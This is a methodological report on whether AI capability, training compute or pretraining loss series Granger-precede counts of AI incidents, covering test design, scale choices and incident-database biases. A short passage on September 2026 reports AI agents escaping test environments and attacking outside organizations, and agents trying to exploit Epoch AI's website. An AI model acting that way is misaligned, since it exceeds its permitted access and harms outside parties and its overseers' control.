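# Granger precedence among AI capability, compute and incident series, and the common-driver problem

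## What it means for one series to lead another

A leading indicator is a series of measurements that regularly moves early enough before another series to give warning of its movements. If AI systems became measurably more capable, or developers used more computing power to train them, some months before the number of harmful incidents rose, a regulator watching the earlier series could inspect products or issue guidance before the harm occurred.

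This report compares three kinds of series. A capability index combines the results of many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, into a single score. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). An incident series counts events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and each incident database has its own definition of an incident.

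Economists long looked for leads by comparing turning points, the dates at which two series peak or bottom out. In *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) reviewed such comparisons for advertising, which generally turned later than the rest of the economy. They objected that the method wastes much of the information in the series and includes no formal test. The usual alternative is Granger precedence, which the literature calls Granger causality. Series X has Granger precedence over series Y when past values of X improve forecasts of Y that already use Y's own past.

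### Granger's definition

The economist Clive Granger took the idea from the mathematician Norbert Wiener and gave it a testable form. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, compares two forecasts of the same series. A forecaster predicts each value of Y as well as possible from everything known up to the period before, then does it again with the history of X struck out. X has precedence over Y if the errors are smaller when the forecaster has X:

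σ²(Y | U) < σ²(Y | U − X)

Here U is all the information in the universe up to the previous period, U − X is the same information without X, and σ² is the variance of the forecast errors. Granger's *Testing for Causality* (1980, reprinted 2001) restates the definition in terms of probabilities, so that X has precedence if leaving it out changes the probability of some outcome for the next value of Y. *A review of the Granger-causality fallacy* (Maziarz, 2015) lists the assumptions behind the definition: the future cannot cause the past, the information contains no redundant series, and causal relations keep the same direction through time. The last assumption is hard to meet for AI, where the products and the incident databases change from year to year.

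Nobody has U, and Granger called it the "one completely unreal aspect" of his definition. He replaced it with a finite list of series and allowed only linear forecasts. With two series on the list, the condition shrinks to

σ²(Y | past Y, past X) < σ²(Y | past Y)

Any finding that one series leads another therefore depends on which series the analysis includes. Granger warned that "spurious causality" may appear between X and Y if the analyst leaves out a third series that drives both.

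Whether one series has precedence over another can depend on which other series the test includes, as a well-known reversal in economics shows. Henschen recounts in *Causality and probability* that Christopher Sims tested the money supply against gross national product (GNP) in 1972 and found that money had precedence over GNP but not the reverse. When Sims later added prices and interest rates and increased the number of lags from eight to twelve, the precedence disappeared, and money accounted for only 4% of the variance in GNP. The added series may not fully explain the change, since he also changed the number of lags. Still, a study that tests capability against incidents and leaves out, say, the number of users could have its result reversed in the same way.

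The restriction to linear forecasts also matters, because incidents are counts. In *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, Chamberlain (1982) judged definitions based on linear prediction inadequate for discrete data and replaced them with one based on conditional independence. Under his definition, capability does not lead incidents if, given past incidents, past capability does not change the probabilities of the present incident count.

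The sampling interval can also change which series appears to lead. Granger showed that if X leads Y by one period but the data cover only every second period, the two can seem to move together, and that sparse sampling can make a one-way influence look like a two-way one. Ashley and his co-authors avoided annual figures for this reason, because earlier research had found that 95 to 100% of the sales response to advertising for individual products came within a year. If a new AI capability led to incidents within weeks, yearly totals would not show which came first.

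### The equations and the F test

To run the test, an analyst regresses each series on past values of both. Such a set of regressions is a vector autoregression, or VAR. A lag is the number of periods between a past value and the value it is used to predict. With Y for incidents, X for capability and two lags of each, the VAR is

Yₜ = a₀ + a₁Yₜ₋₁ + a₂Yₜ₋₂ + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + b₂Xₜ₋₂ + eₜ

Xₜ = c₀ + c₁Xₜ₋₁ + c₂Xₜ₋₂ + d₁Yₜ₋₁ + d₂Yₜ₋₂ + uₜ

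The analyst estimates the coefficients by least squares, and e and u are the remaining errors. Capability has no precedence over incidents if b₁ and b₂ are both zero. The coefficients d₁ and d₂ cover the opposite direction, and Granger calls it feedback when precedence runs both ways. Baum, Hurn and Otero write the same system for any number of lags and test the lags of one series jointly. This is sensible because successive values of an index resemble each other, so a regression may fail to separate the effect of last quarter's value from that of the quarter before, even when the two together clearly improve the prediction.

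The common form of the test uses an F statistic. In SAS's *Bivariate Granger Causality Test*, a worked example from the statistical software company, the two series are gasoline prices and gross domestic product, and the motive is that large rises in the price of petroleum came before nearly all postwar recessions. For incidents and capability, the analyst fits the incident equation twice. The first fit uses past incidents only and leaves a sum of squared errors SSR₀. The second adds past capability and leaves SSR₁. Then

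F = [(SSR₀ − SSR₁) / q] / [SSR₁ / (n − k)]

where q is the number of capability terms added, n the number of usable periods and k the number of coefficients in the larger equation. Adding terms almost always lowers the squared error a little, even if the terms are random numbers. The formula therefore sets the improvement per added term against the error that remains per degree of freedom (n − k).

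An invented example with 38 quarters of data has 36 usable ones, because the first two serve only as lags. The larger equation has five coefficients (a constant, two for past incidents and two for past capability), which leaves 31 degrees of freedom. If adding capability cuts the squared error from 100 to 80, then F = (20/2) / (80/31), or about 3.9. If b₁ and b₂ were really zero, an F at least that large would turn up about 3 times in 100. (With exactly two added terms, this probability is 80/100 raised to the power 31/2.) The result narrowly passes the usual 5% threshold, which is an F of about 3.3 and corresponds to a fall in squared error from 100 to about 82.

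The analyst may conclude that in this sample, with only these two series considered, past capability improved linear one-quarter-ahead predictions of incidents by more than chance would readily explain. The gain is modest, with the typical error falling from 1.74 to 1.61, or by about 8%, after adjusting for the extra coefficients. A large F does not show that incidents rise after capability does. It depends only on the size of the improvement, and negative values of b₁ and b₂ could produce the same 3.9, so the analyst also has to look at the coefficients. The figure of 3 in 100 is valid only if the series are stationary and the sample is reasonably long, and AI series are mostly short and fast-growing.

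A statistically significant lead can also be too short to be useful. Granger defined the "causality lag" as the shortest delay at which past values of X help predict Y, with more recent values giving no help. Suppose the lag in the invented case is one quarter and all the improvement comes from the most recent value. The capability score for January to March then helps predict incidents in April to June. If that score is published in mid-May, half of the period it was meant to warn about has already passed.

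### Coming first, predicting and causing

For two series X and Y, it is easy to confuse the claims that X comes first, that X helps to predict Y, and that changing X would change Y. Each claim needs its own evidence.

The weakest of these claims is that X comes first. Maziarz describes companies that foresee inflation and buy goods before prices go up. The purchases come first, but the companies buy because they expect prices to rise. A developer that expects heavy demand might likewise buy computing power before the demand arrives. A series can also come first without improving a forecast. If incidents grow by 10% every quarter, their own past is enough to predict them, and an earlier rise in capability adds no information. Granger noted that, under his definition, no other series can have precedence over one that can be predicted exactly from its own past.

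The F test assesses whether X helps to predict Y, which can be true even when X has no effect on Y. The standard illustration is a barometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) describes a drop in atmospheric pressure that lowers the column of mercury and, shortly afterwards, brings a storm. Someone with no other instrument gets real warning from the barometer, but forcing the mercury down by hand would not bring on a storm. Philosophers say that the pressure "screens off" the mercury from the storm, because once the pressure is known, the reading makes no difference to the probability of a storm.

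Atmospheric pressure is a common driver here, a third factor that moves two series, possibly after different delays, so that one seems to lead the other. Funding is an obvious candidate in AI. New investment could raise training compute in the spring and, through new products and more users, raise incidents in the autumn. Compute would then have Granger precedence over incidents even if it had no effect on them. The review *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) gives the same warning about recordings of brain activity: two signals that share a driver can pass the test even though manipulating one would not change the other. Hendry (2017), in *Granger Causality*, describes a related problem. The variable that determines Y may be missing from the equations, while X, which is highly correlated with that variable, gets a significant coefficient in its place.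 He grants that such an X may still improve forecasts, "if the world does not change".

A regulator who only wants to know when to be on guard can use a series that predicts incidents without causing them. A regulator who wants to reduce incidents by capping training compute needs to know that changing compute would change incidents. The economist Kevin Hoover makes this distinction in Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger*. Granger precedence concerns "predictability and not control", so even a firm finding that money has precedence over GNP would not show that the Federal Reserve could use money to steer the economy. Henschen explains the difference by how one interprets the VAR. One can forecast Y by observing X and calculating the expected value of Y, but predicting what Y would be if someone set X to a chosen value requires assuming that the equation describes a causal mechanism, which the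 data behind the F test do not establish.

X can also affect Y without having precedence over it. Henschen shows that this can happen when a direct effect and a delayed one cancel. Suppose that each extra point of capability adds 0.5 incidents in the same quarter and removes 0.4 in the next, because safeguards improve. Suppose also that 0.8 of any rise in capability carries over from one quarter to the next. An extra point of capability last quarter then changes this quarter's incident forecast by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0. The test would find no precedence, even though capability was causing incidents.

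Maziarz concludes from such difficulties that no result of the test has any "epistemic utility" for an investigator with no prior knowledge of the subject. That seems fair if the aim is to infer causes from the test, but it is too harsh on forecasting, where a model that keeps predicting new data better than its rival is useful whatever the mechanism.

### How Granger meant the test to be used

Granger intended his concept to be tested out of sample, on data not used to fit the model. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013) report in *Clive Granger*, a memoir for the British Academy, that he was disappointed to see it used mainly for in-sample testing, in which the same observations are used to fit the model and to judge it. The invented F of 3.9 comes from an in-sample test. In *Testing for Causality*, Granger also advised a Bayesian reading of the results, in which the analyst's earlier beliefs about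 the causal link are combined with the test result.

Granger's study of advertising with Ashley and Schmalensee shows the procedure. Companies often set their advertising budgets based on their sales, so a correlation between advertising and consumer spending could reflect influence in either direction. For each series, the three economists fitted one model using only its own past and another that also used the past of the other series. They then forecast later data one step at a time and compared the models' mean squared errors. Past advertising did not significantly improve the forecasts of consumption. There was some evidence that past consumption improved the forecasts of advertising, the reverse of what we would expect if advertising drove spending.

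## Building the capability and compute series

Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee could measure advertising and consumption in dollars at regular intervals. AI capability has no natural unit. Training compute does, but developers often keep the figure secret, and models come out at irregular dates. An analyst therefore has to choose how to score each model, which date to give it, and how to turn scattered releases into one value per month or quarter. Any of these choices can create or remove a lead of one series over another.

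### Scoring capability

The simplest capability series is the best score so far on one benchmark, but one benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, went from almost entirely unsolved to fully solved in about a year. Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.5* lists that model, from November 2025, at 5% on the current version of the benchmark and the best score at 100%. Until late 2025 most models scored near zero, so even large differences in ability hardly affected the scores. The best score then rose steeply to its maximum, and better models can no longer raise it. If incidents kept growing after that, a regression would wrongly suggest that they were no longer related to capability.

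*A benchmark is a sensor* explains that 1,000 questions of similar difficulty separate models well only near that difficulty. Spreading the same questions over many levels widens the range a benchmark can measure, but it leaves few questions at each level and makes the results noisy.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

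expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

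Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two. If several models score 90% on the old one and 10% on the new one, the new one must lie much higher on the scale. These links let Epoch compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they share no benchmarks. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling give little information about its position. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to those two.

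The fit uses no release dates or compute figures. This matters for a precedence test because an index fitted with compute data would be partly predictable from compute by construction. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. The best score was 173 in late 2026.

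The main alternative is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR measured it on 228 software tasks. Engineers attempted each task against the clock, typically about four times, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's value. Each AI then attempted the tasks repeatedly without help. METR's original method fits a curve to its successes and failures:

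log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The horizon, 2^(a/b), is the value of t at which p is one half. For GPT-4 it is about 4 minutes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a factor of ten per year. METR's older estimate, cited in *METR Time Horizons*, was 7 months, or a little over a factor of three per year. The best public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours.

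The length of METR's tasks also limits the time horizons it can measure. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Longer tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost more than a million dollars.

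The human times are themselves uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. In a VAR on log horizons, the constant term absorbs any error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor. However, the trend would be distorted if METR had timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

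### Whether equal steps are equal

A regression uses the size of each change, so it matters whether a rise from 140 to 145 is the same amount of progress as a rise from 165 to 170. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that nobody can know this. He finds no interval scale for AI capability, meaning a scale on which one unit is always the same amount, as with degrees Celsius. We can usually use benchmark scores to judge which of two models is better, but Lewis denies that we can use them to measure how much better it is.

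An invented example shows how the choice of scale can change the date of the largest step. Suppose the best time horizon is 3 minutes in the first quarter, then 24, 96 and 192 minutes in the next three. The table gives the size of each step on three scales. The third is based on Nguyen and Fithian's finding that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. For simplicity, difficulty on this scale is constant over that range and rises by one unit with each doubling beyond 30 minutes.

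| Quarter | Horizon | Step in minutes | Step in doublings | Step in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 min | – | – | – |
| 2 | 24 min | 21 | **3** | 0 |
| 3 | 96 min | 72 | 2 | **1.7** |
| 4 | 192 min | **96** | 1 | 1 |

The largest jump in capability comes in the fourth quarter if we count minutes, in the second if we count doublings, and in the third if we count difficulty. If incidents surged in the fourth quarter, capability would seem to lead them by two quarters using doublings, by one quarter using difficulty, and not at all using minutes, although every column has the same models in the same order.

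The problem may be milder in METR's actual data. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it to human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's log horizons. The horizons may therefore work reasonably well as an ability scale, even if "minutes" is a misleading name for the unit. But this does not answer Lewis's objection, because the spacing of ability estimates from a statistical model also comes from the model's assumptions.

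The choice of tasks matters as well as the choice of scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures (the ECI, the log time horizon and a mathematics index), but not on an index from WeirdML, where models get five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch cautions that developers have worked hardest on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. There is no reason to expect incidents to follow those skills in particular. A lead that appears with one measure but not with another deserves little trust.

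### Compute and pretraining loss

FLOP are a proper unit, so Lewis's objection does not apply to compute, but the numbers are hard to find. Epoch AI collects estimates for many models, and outsiders generally make them in one of two ways. If they know the model's size, they multiply 6 by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For example, one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If they know the hardware instead, they multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed the chips achieved.

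Errors in the inputs multiply too. If the parameter count and the token count could each be wrong by a factor of two, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of four. In a series that grows fourfold per year, an error of that size puts a model a year ahead of or behind its true place on the trend.

Missing data are probably more damaging than errors because the gaps are not random. According to a comment under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, and closed models set most of the capability records. A series of the largest known training run could go flat because developers stopped publishing figures.

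Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is also a shrinking share of training compute. Developers now follow it with large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. A commentator in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* judged that reinforcement learning used almost as much compute as pretraining for Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5. If a developer keeps pretraining at 100 units of compute and raises reinforcement learning from 5 to 95, total training compute nearly doubles, but a series that counts only pretraining does not change.

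A newer candidate became available in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over all tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI measures it on its own unpublished code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had reached about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

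METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the 13 released models and places the bend in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the ratio lies between four and ten depending on how one fits the trend.

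The cause of the bend in February is open to dispute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. If so, the bend reflects one company catching up, and we should not expect a matching bend in industry-wide incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which alone can change the average loss per token, and that the test set is small. He still doubts that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact.

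The loss also doesn't reflect changes made after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) made this one of his main points in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. According to The Rupture Brief, his figures give GPT-4o and o1 the same loss, about 0.904, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Techkoll reports the reverse in 2026, when OpenAI's loss curve bent but neither the ECI nor METR's own index did. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that using them better raises benchmark results without changing the loss.

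Pretraining loss is therefore better as a separate series than as a replacement for the capability index. The series is currently too short for the VAR described earlier. It has 13 irregular points, all from one company, and a bend near the end. Other companies' data cannot extend it because each company measures loss on different text.

### From releases to a regular series

A VAR needs one value per period. Most capability charts use a best-so-far series, which keeps the highest score any model has reached. The alternative is an average over the models released in each period, and the two can move in opposite directions. In Epoch's September 2026 table, the record rose from 156.2 in February 2026 to 161.7 in April. The average fell slightly, from 150.5 for the nine models released in February to 150.2 for the thirteen released in April, as small and cheap models came out alongside the record-setters.

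The better choice depends on where incidents come from. If incidents require abilities that only the strongest model has, the record is the right series. But most incidents probably involve widely used products, so an average weighted by each model's number of users would be better if developers published those numbers.

The industry record also may not show which company is making the progress, so an acceleration in it may reflect a change at only one company. nostalgebraist pointed out in November 2026 (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) that the 2024 speedup was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed a similar speedup only in late 2025, after which Anthropic caught up and took the lead.

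This example of a best-so-far series covers six invented quarters. No developer releases a model in the third quarter, and the models released in the second and fifth quarters fall short of the record.

| Quarter | Best new model | Best so far | Change | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 140 | – | 140 |
| 2 | 138 | 140 | 0 | 143 |
| 3 | none | 140 | 0 | 146 |
| 4 | 149 | 149 | +9 | 149 |
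| 5 | 147 | 149 | 0 | 150 |
| 6 | 151 | 151 | +2 | 151 |

Developers may have improved their models steadily, but the series is flat for two quarters and then jumps by nine points. Any apparent lead over incidents depends almost entirely on that one jump. Analysts often use changes instead of levels for fast-growing series, and here most of the changes are zero. Release timing can also produce a false lead, because a launch raises the record and brings in new users at the same time.

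For a precedence test, the last capability record can be carried forward until a new model beats it. This is accurate, since the best available model has not changed, and it uses no information from the future. Drawing a straight line from each record to the next would be a serious mistake in such a test. The interpolated value of 143 in the second quarter depends on a model released in the fourth, so a regression that uses it to predict incidents in the third quarter relies on future information. Epoch interpolated this way in one of the four versions of the data for its study of acceleration, so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress. That is sensible for describing a trend, and Epoch's broad conclusions held in all four versions. If the series is an average of new models, a quarter without releases has no value, and the analyst can carry forward the average of the models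 still on sale.

Longer periods reduce the number of gaps. Epoch's table lists thirteen record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026. They fall in 13 of the 22 months, but every quarter has at least one. Longer periods also shrink the sample, since March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, to June 2026 spans 40 months but only 14 quarters. With two lags and five coefficients, the quarterly regression would have 7 degrees of freedom, against 31 in the previous section's invented example. Monthly data with carried-forward records give a larger sample, but the repeated values add little information.

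Some of the record-setting margins are also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3, with a 90% interval from 148.9 to 152.5, and beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points. Because the series keeps only the highest estimates, it tends to select models whose scores are overestimated.

### Choosing the date

A model has several dates: the end of training, the start of internal use, the public release and the publication of its scores. Suppose a model finishes training in January and its developer releases it in May. If the analyst dates compute by the end of training and capability by release, compute leads capability by four months. Every model with the same delay would show the same lead, whatever the relation between compute and capability. Both series should therefore use the same kind of date unless the delay itself is the subject of the study.

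The end of training is the date closest to when a capability first exists, but developers rarely announce it. Internal use matters for incidents inside the companies and is almost as hard to date. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two unreleased Anthropic models on a METR graph shared dates with public models, and took each pair to be different versions of the same pretrained model. The scores within each pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the graph's trend.

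Release dates suit a study of how capability might affect reported incidents because they are public and mark when outside users can first come to harm. The dates still need checking, since Epoch's table gives the model it labels "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" a release date of January 25, 2024, which would move it from the last quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024. The public may also use a different system from the one tested. After Claude Fable 5 came out, its safeguards passed some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of tasks in one evaluator's index, and that evaluators disagreed on whether to count those answers. The mixed system seems the better choice for predicting incidents because it is the one people use.

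Only the publication date works for early warning, because a regulator cannot act on a score before it is published. The delay is sometimes short. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and by June 16 a post that ProPakistani reproduced had announced its record on the ECI. The delay was much longer for OpenAI's loss series, where the bend dates from February 2026 but outsiders first saw it on November 22.

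Published scores also change, because Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in. The earlier table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* listed Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was ahead, at 153.3 to 153.1. The early part of the index was never available in real time, because the paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), appeared more than two years after GPT-4. To know what a forecaster could have seen, an analyst has to save each version of the table and, for the years before the index existed, use the individual benchmark scores available at the time.

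## Building the incident series

Epoch AI and METR get capability scores by testing models, but no one can test for harm in the same way. The main incident databases rely on news stories, so they can include a harm only if someone noticed it, blamed an AI system and made it public. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much people use AI, and how often that use causes harm. If capability Granger-precedes the count, any of these could be the reason.

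### What the sources count

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has collected incidents since 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether it qualifies. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses the AIID as its main source of incidents, lists 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024, a rise of 55%. The annual number had stayed under 100 until 2022. Stanford HAI cautions that the coverage leans toward English-language media and prominent cases, and that the totals for past years keep changing.

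The AIID had reached Incident 1828 by mid-November 2026. Its incident numbers reflect how fast editors work, which is not the same as how fast harm occurs. The editors added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 from May to July 2026, according to Atherton, who writes the database's roundups. In the later *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) warns against reading clusters of incidents as measures of frequency. Fake videos around an election in Kosovo led him to search the local press and work backward in time. Because of that search, Kosovo, which had hardly appeared in the database before, accounts for at least 15 of the 148 new incidents.

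The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software then classifies the events. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AIID has for all of 2025.

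By December 5, 2026, the monitor had about 19,660 entries, including hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. Five of the eight entries dated December 5 are hazards, among them a warning about AI from the head of MI6 and a fund to protect cryptocurrencies from future AI attacks. Two entries from the previous day cover the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, which investors sold for fear that AI would break its encryption. Hazards are a poor choice for a precedence test because an impressive new model provokes warnings, which the software counts as hazards. Capability would therefore lead the hazard count even if nobody came to harm.

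OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a procedure that the monitor used only until November 2024, so a jump around that date may come from the change in software. Such a change is a structural break, a date after which two series relate differently or one of them is recorded differently.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tracker uses the AIID's reports, so it cannot confirm the AIID's total. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that language models sort the reports by type and severity of harm, which helps an analyst who wants a series for fraud alone, for example. The labels are uncertain, however. Two human experts who rated the severity of ten incidents reached an agreement score of only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The MIT team plans to reclassify all the reports with a newer model. An analyst who joined old labels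 for early years to new labels for later ones would create an artificial break in the series.

The Loss of Control Observatory searches posts on X instead of news for cases of AI systems acting outside their users' control. It counted 158 cases in June 2026 and 306 in July. The number could have nearly doubled because AI agents failed more often, because more people used them, or because a widely shared post encouraged others to tell similar stories.

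Stanford HAI notes that the AIID and the OECD monitor both show a sharp increase in incidents. Both depend on the press, so more journalism about AI would raise both counts, which weakens the evidence that incidents themselves have become more common. The OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even as their number has grown.

### From a harm to a recorded incident

In March 2026, criminals apparently used an AI-generated voice to impersonate a Washington man's daughter in a $13,000 extortion scam, which the AIID lists as Incident 1482. A scam like this must go through six steps before it adds one to an incident series, and each step can change over time.

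**Detection.** Someone has to realize the voice was fake. People who have read about voice cloning are more likely to suspect it, so news coverage alone can raise the number of scams that victims discover. Inside companies, detection depends partly on monitoring software. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Better monitors could raise the count without any increase in failures.

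Someone then has to attribute the incident to AI. The AIID describes the voice in Incident 1482 as "purported" AI, since a parent who gets such a call can rarely prove how the voice was produced. Better voice clones are harder to recognize, which would lower the count. But people who know how good the clones have become may blame AI for a call from a human impersonator, which would raise it. Capability can therefore raise or lower the number of recorded incidents without changing the number of scams.

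For an incident to be counted, a police officer, bank or company has to record that AI was involved, so a new box on a complaint form could be enough to change the numbers. New reporting laws can also affect them. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires companies to report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

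**Disclosure.** The record has to become public. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's rules do not require authorities to publish the reports they receive, and that California's law and New York's, which applies from 2027, do not require publication either. These laws could therefore produce many more records without changing the public databases.

In the capture step, an editor or a program has to find the story. Atherton's search in Kosovo and the OECD's new software both changed this step. According to the AI Incident Database, its contents are representative of "public incidents", not of all the incidents known within the industry.

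An event has to fit the database's definition, and someone has to decide how many incidents to count it as. The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts near misses, but the EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. The AIID gives the same weight to Incident 1482, which concerns one family, and Incident 1824, in which a Taiwanese ring allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people, because it counts each as a single incident.

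Counting harms instead of database entries can change an incident series by orders of magnitude. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise, though three of the 2025 entries report safety tests. They then estimated how many separate harms the entries described and got 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, a rise of at least 5,000-fold. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few entries that describe large groups of users, including one based on a statement by OpenAI. A regression on the estimated harms would therefore mainly detect the date of OpenAI's statement.

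The pass rates of the six steps multiply, so if 80% of harms pass each step, only 0.8⁶, or 26%, reach the series. A constant share would do little damage, because the recorded count would still grow at the same rate as harm. But if the share of harms that pass a single step rises from 40% to 62%, the recorded count rises by 55%, as much as the AIID's count rose from 2024 to 2025, with no increase in harm.

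### The disclosures of September 2026

In September 2026, AI companies disclosed incidents involving their own systems. The subject was still news in December, when an entry in the OECD monitor reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had said their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside organizations.

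An analyst should treat September 2026 as a possible structural break. Companies know about many failures that outsiders cannot see, and if they begin to publish them, the incident count will rise even if the number of failures stays the same. Other organizations may do the same. In November, Epoch AI published a report about AI agents that had tried to exploit its website during another firm's safety tests, which became Incident 1828.

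The analyst can date incidents by when they were reported or when they happened, but neither series shows when such failures became more common. Report dates cluster the incidents in September, so any notable model released in the summer will seem to have led them. Occurrence dates spread them over earlier months, and the rise begins at the point in their records where the companies started searching.

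The usual remedy is to add a variable to the incident equation that is 0 before September 2026 and 1 from then on, so that its coefficient absorbs a lasting change in level. But with monthly data to the end of November, the coefficient would be estimated from three observations after the change, too few to tell a lasting change from a single burst. For now, it seems better to put incidents that companies disclosed about themselves in a separate series and check whether any lead holds without them.

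### Checking the AIID against mandatory reports

For most kinds of harm, nobody knows the true number of incidents, so a database's count can't be checked against it. Self-driving cars in California are an exception. Companies that test them on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and their miles driven every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these reports to check the AIID.

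Their AIID data consist of 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, described in 565 news reports. There were no incidents in 57% of the months. In the period both sources cover, the AIID has 0 to 4 incidents a month and the DMV has up to 22 collisions.

The AIID and DMV series barely move together. Their correlation is 0.123, so each accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Abraham and colleagues also shifted the AIID series by up to six months in either direction. The correlation was highest, at 0.199, with the AIID series two months behind the DMV series, but this was not statistically significant.

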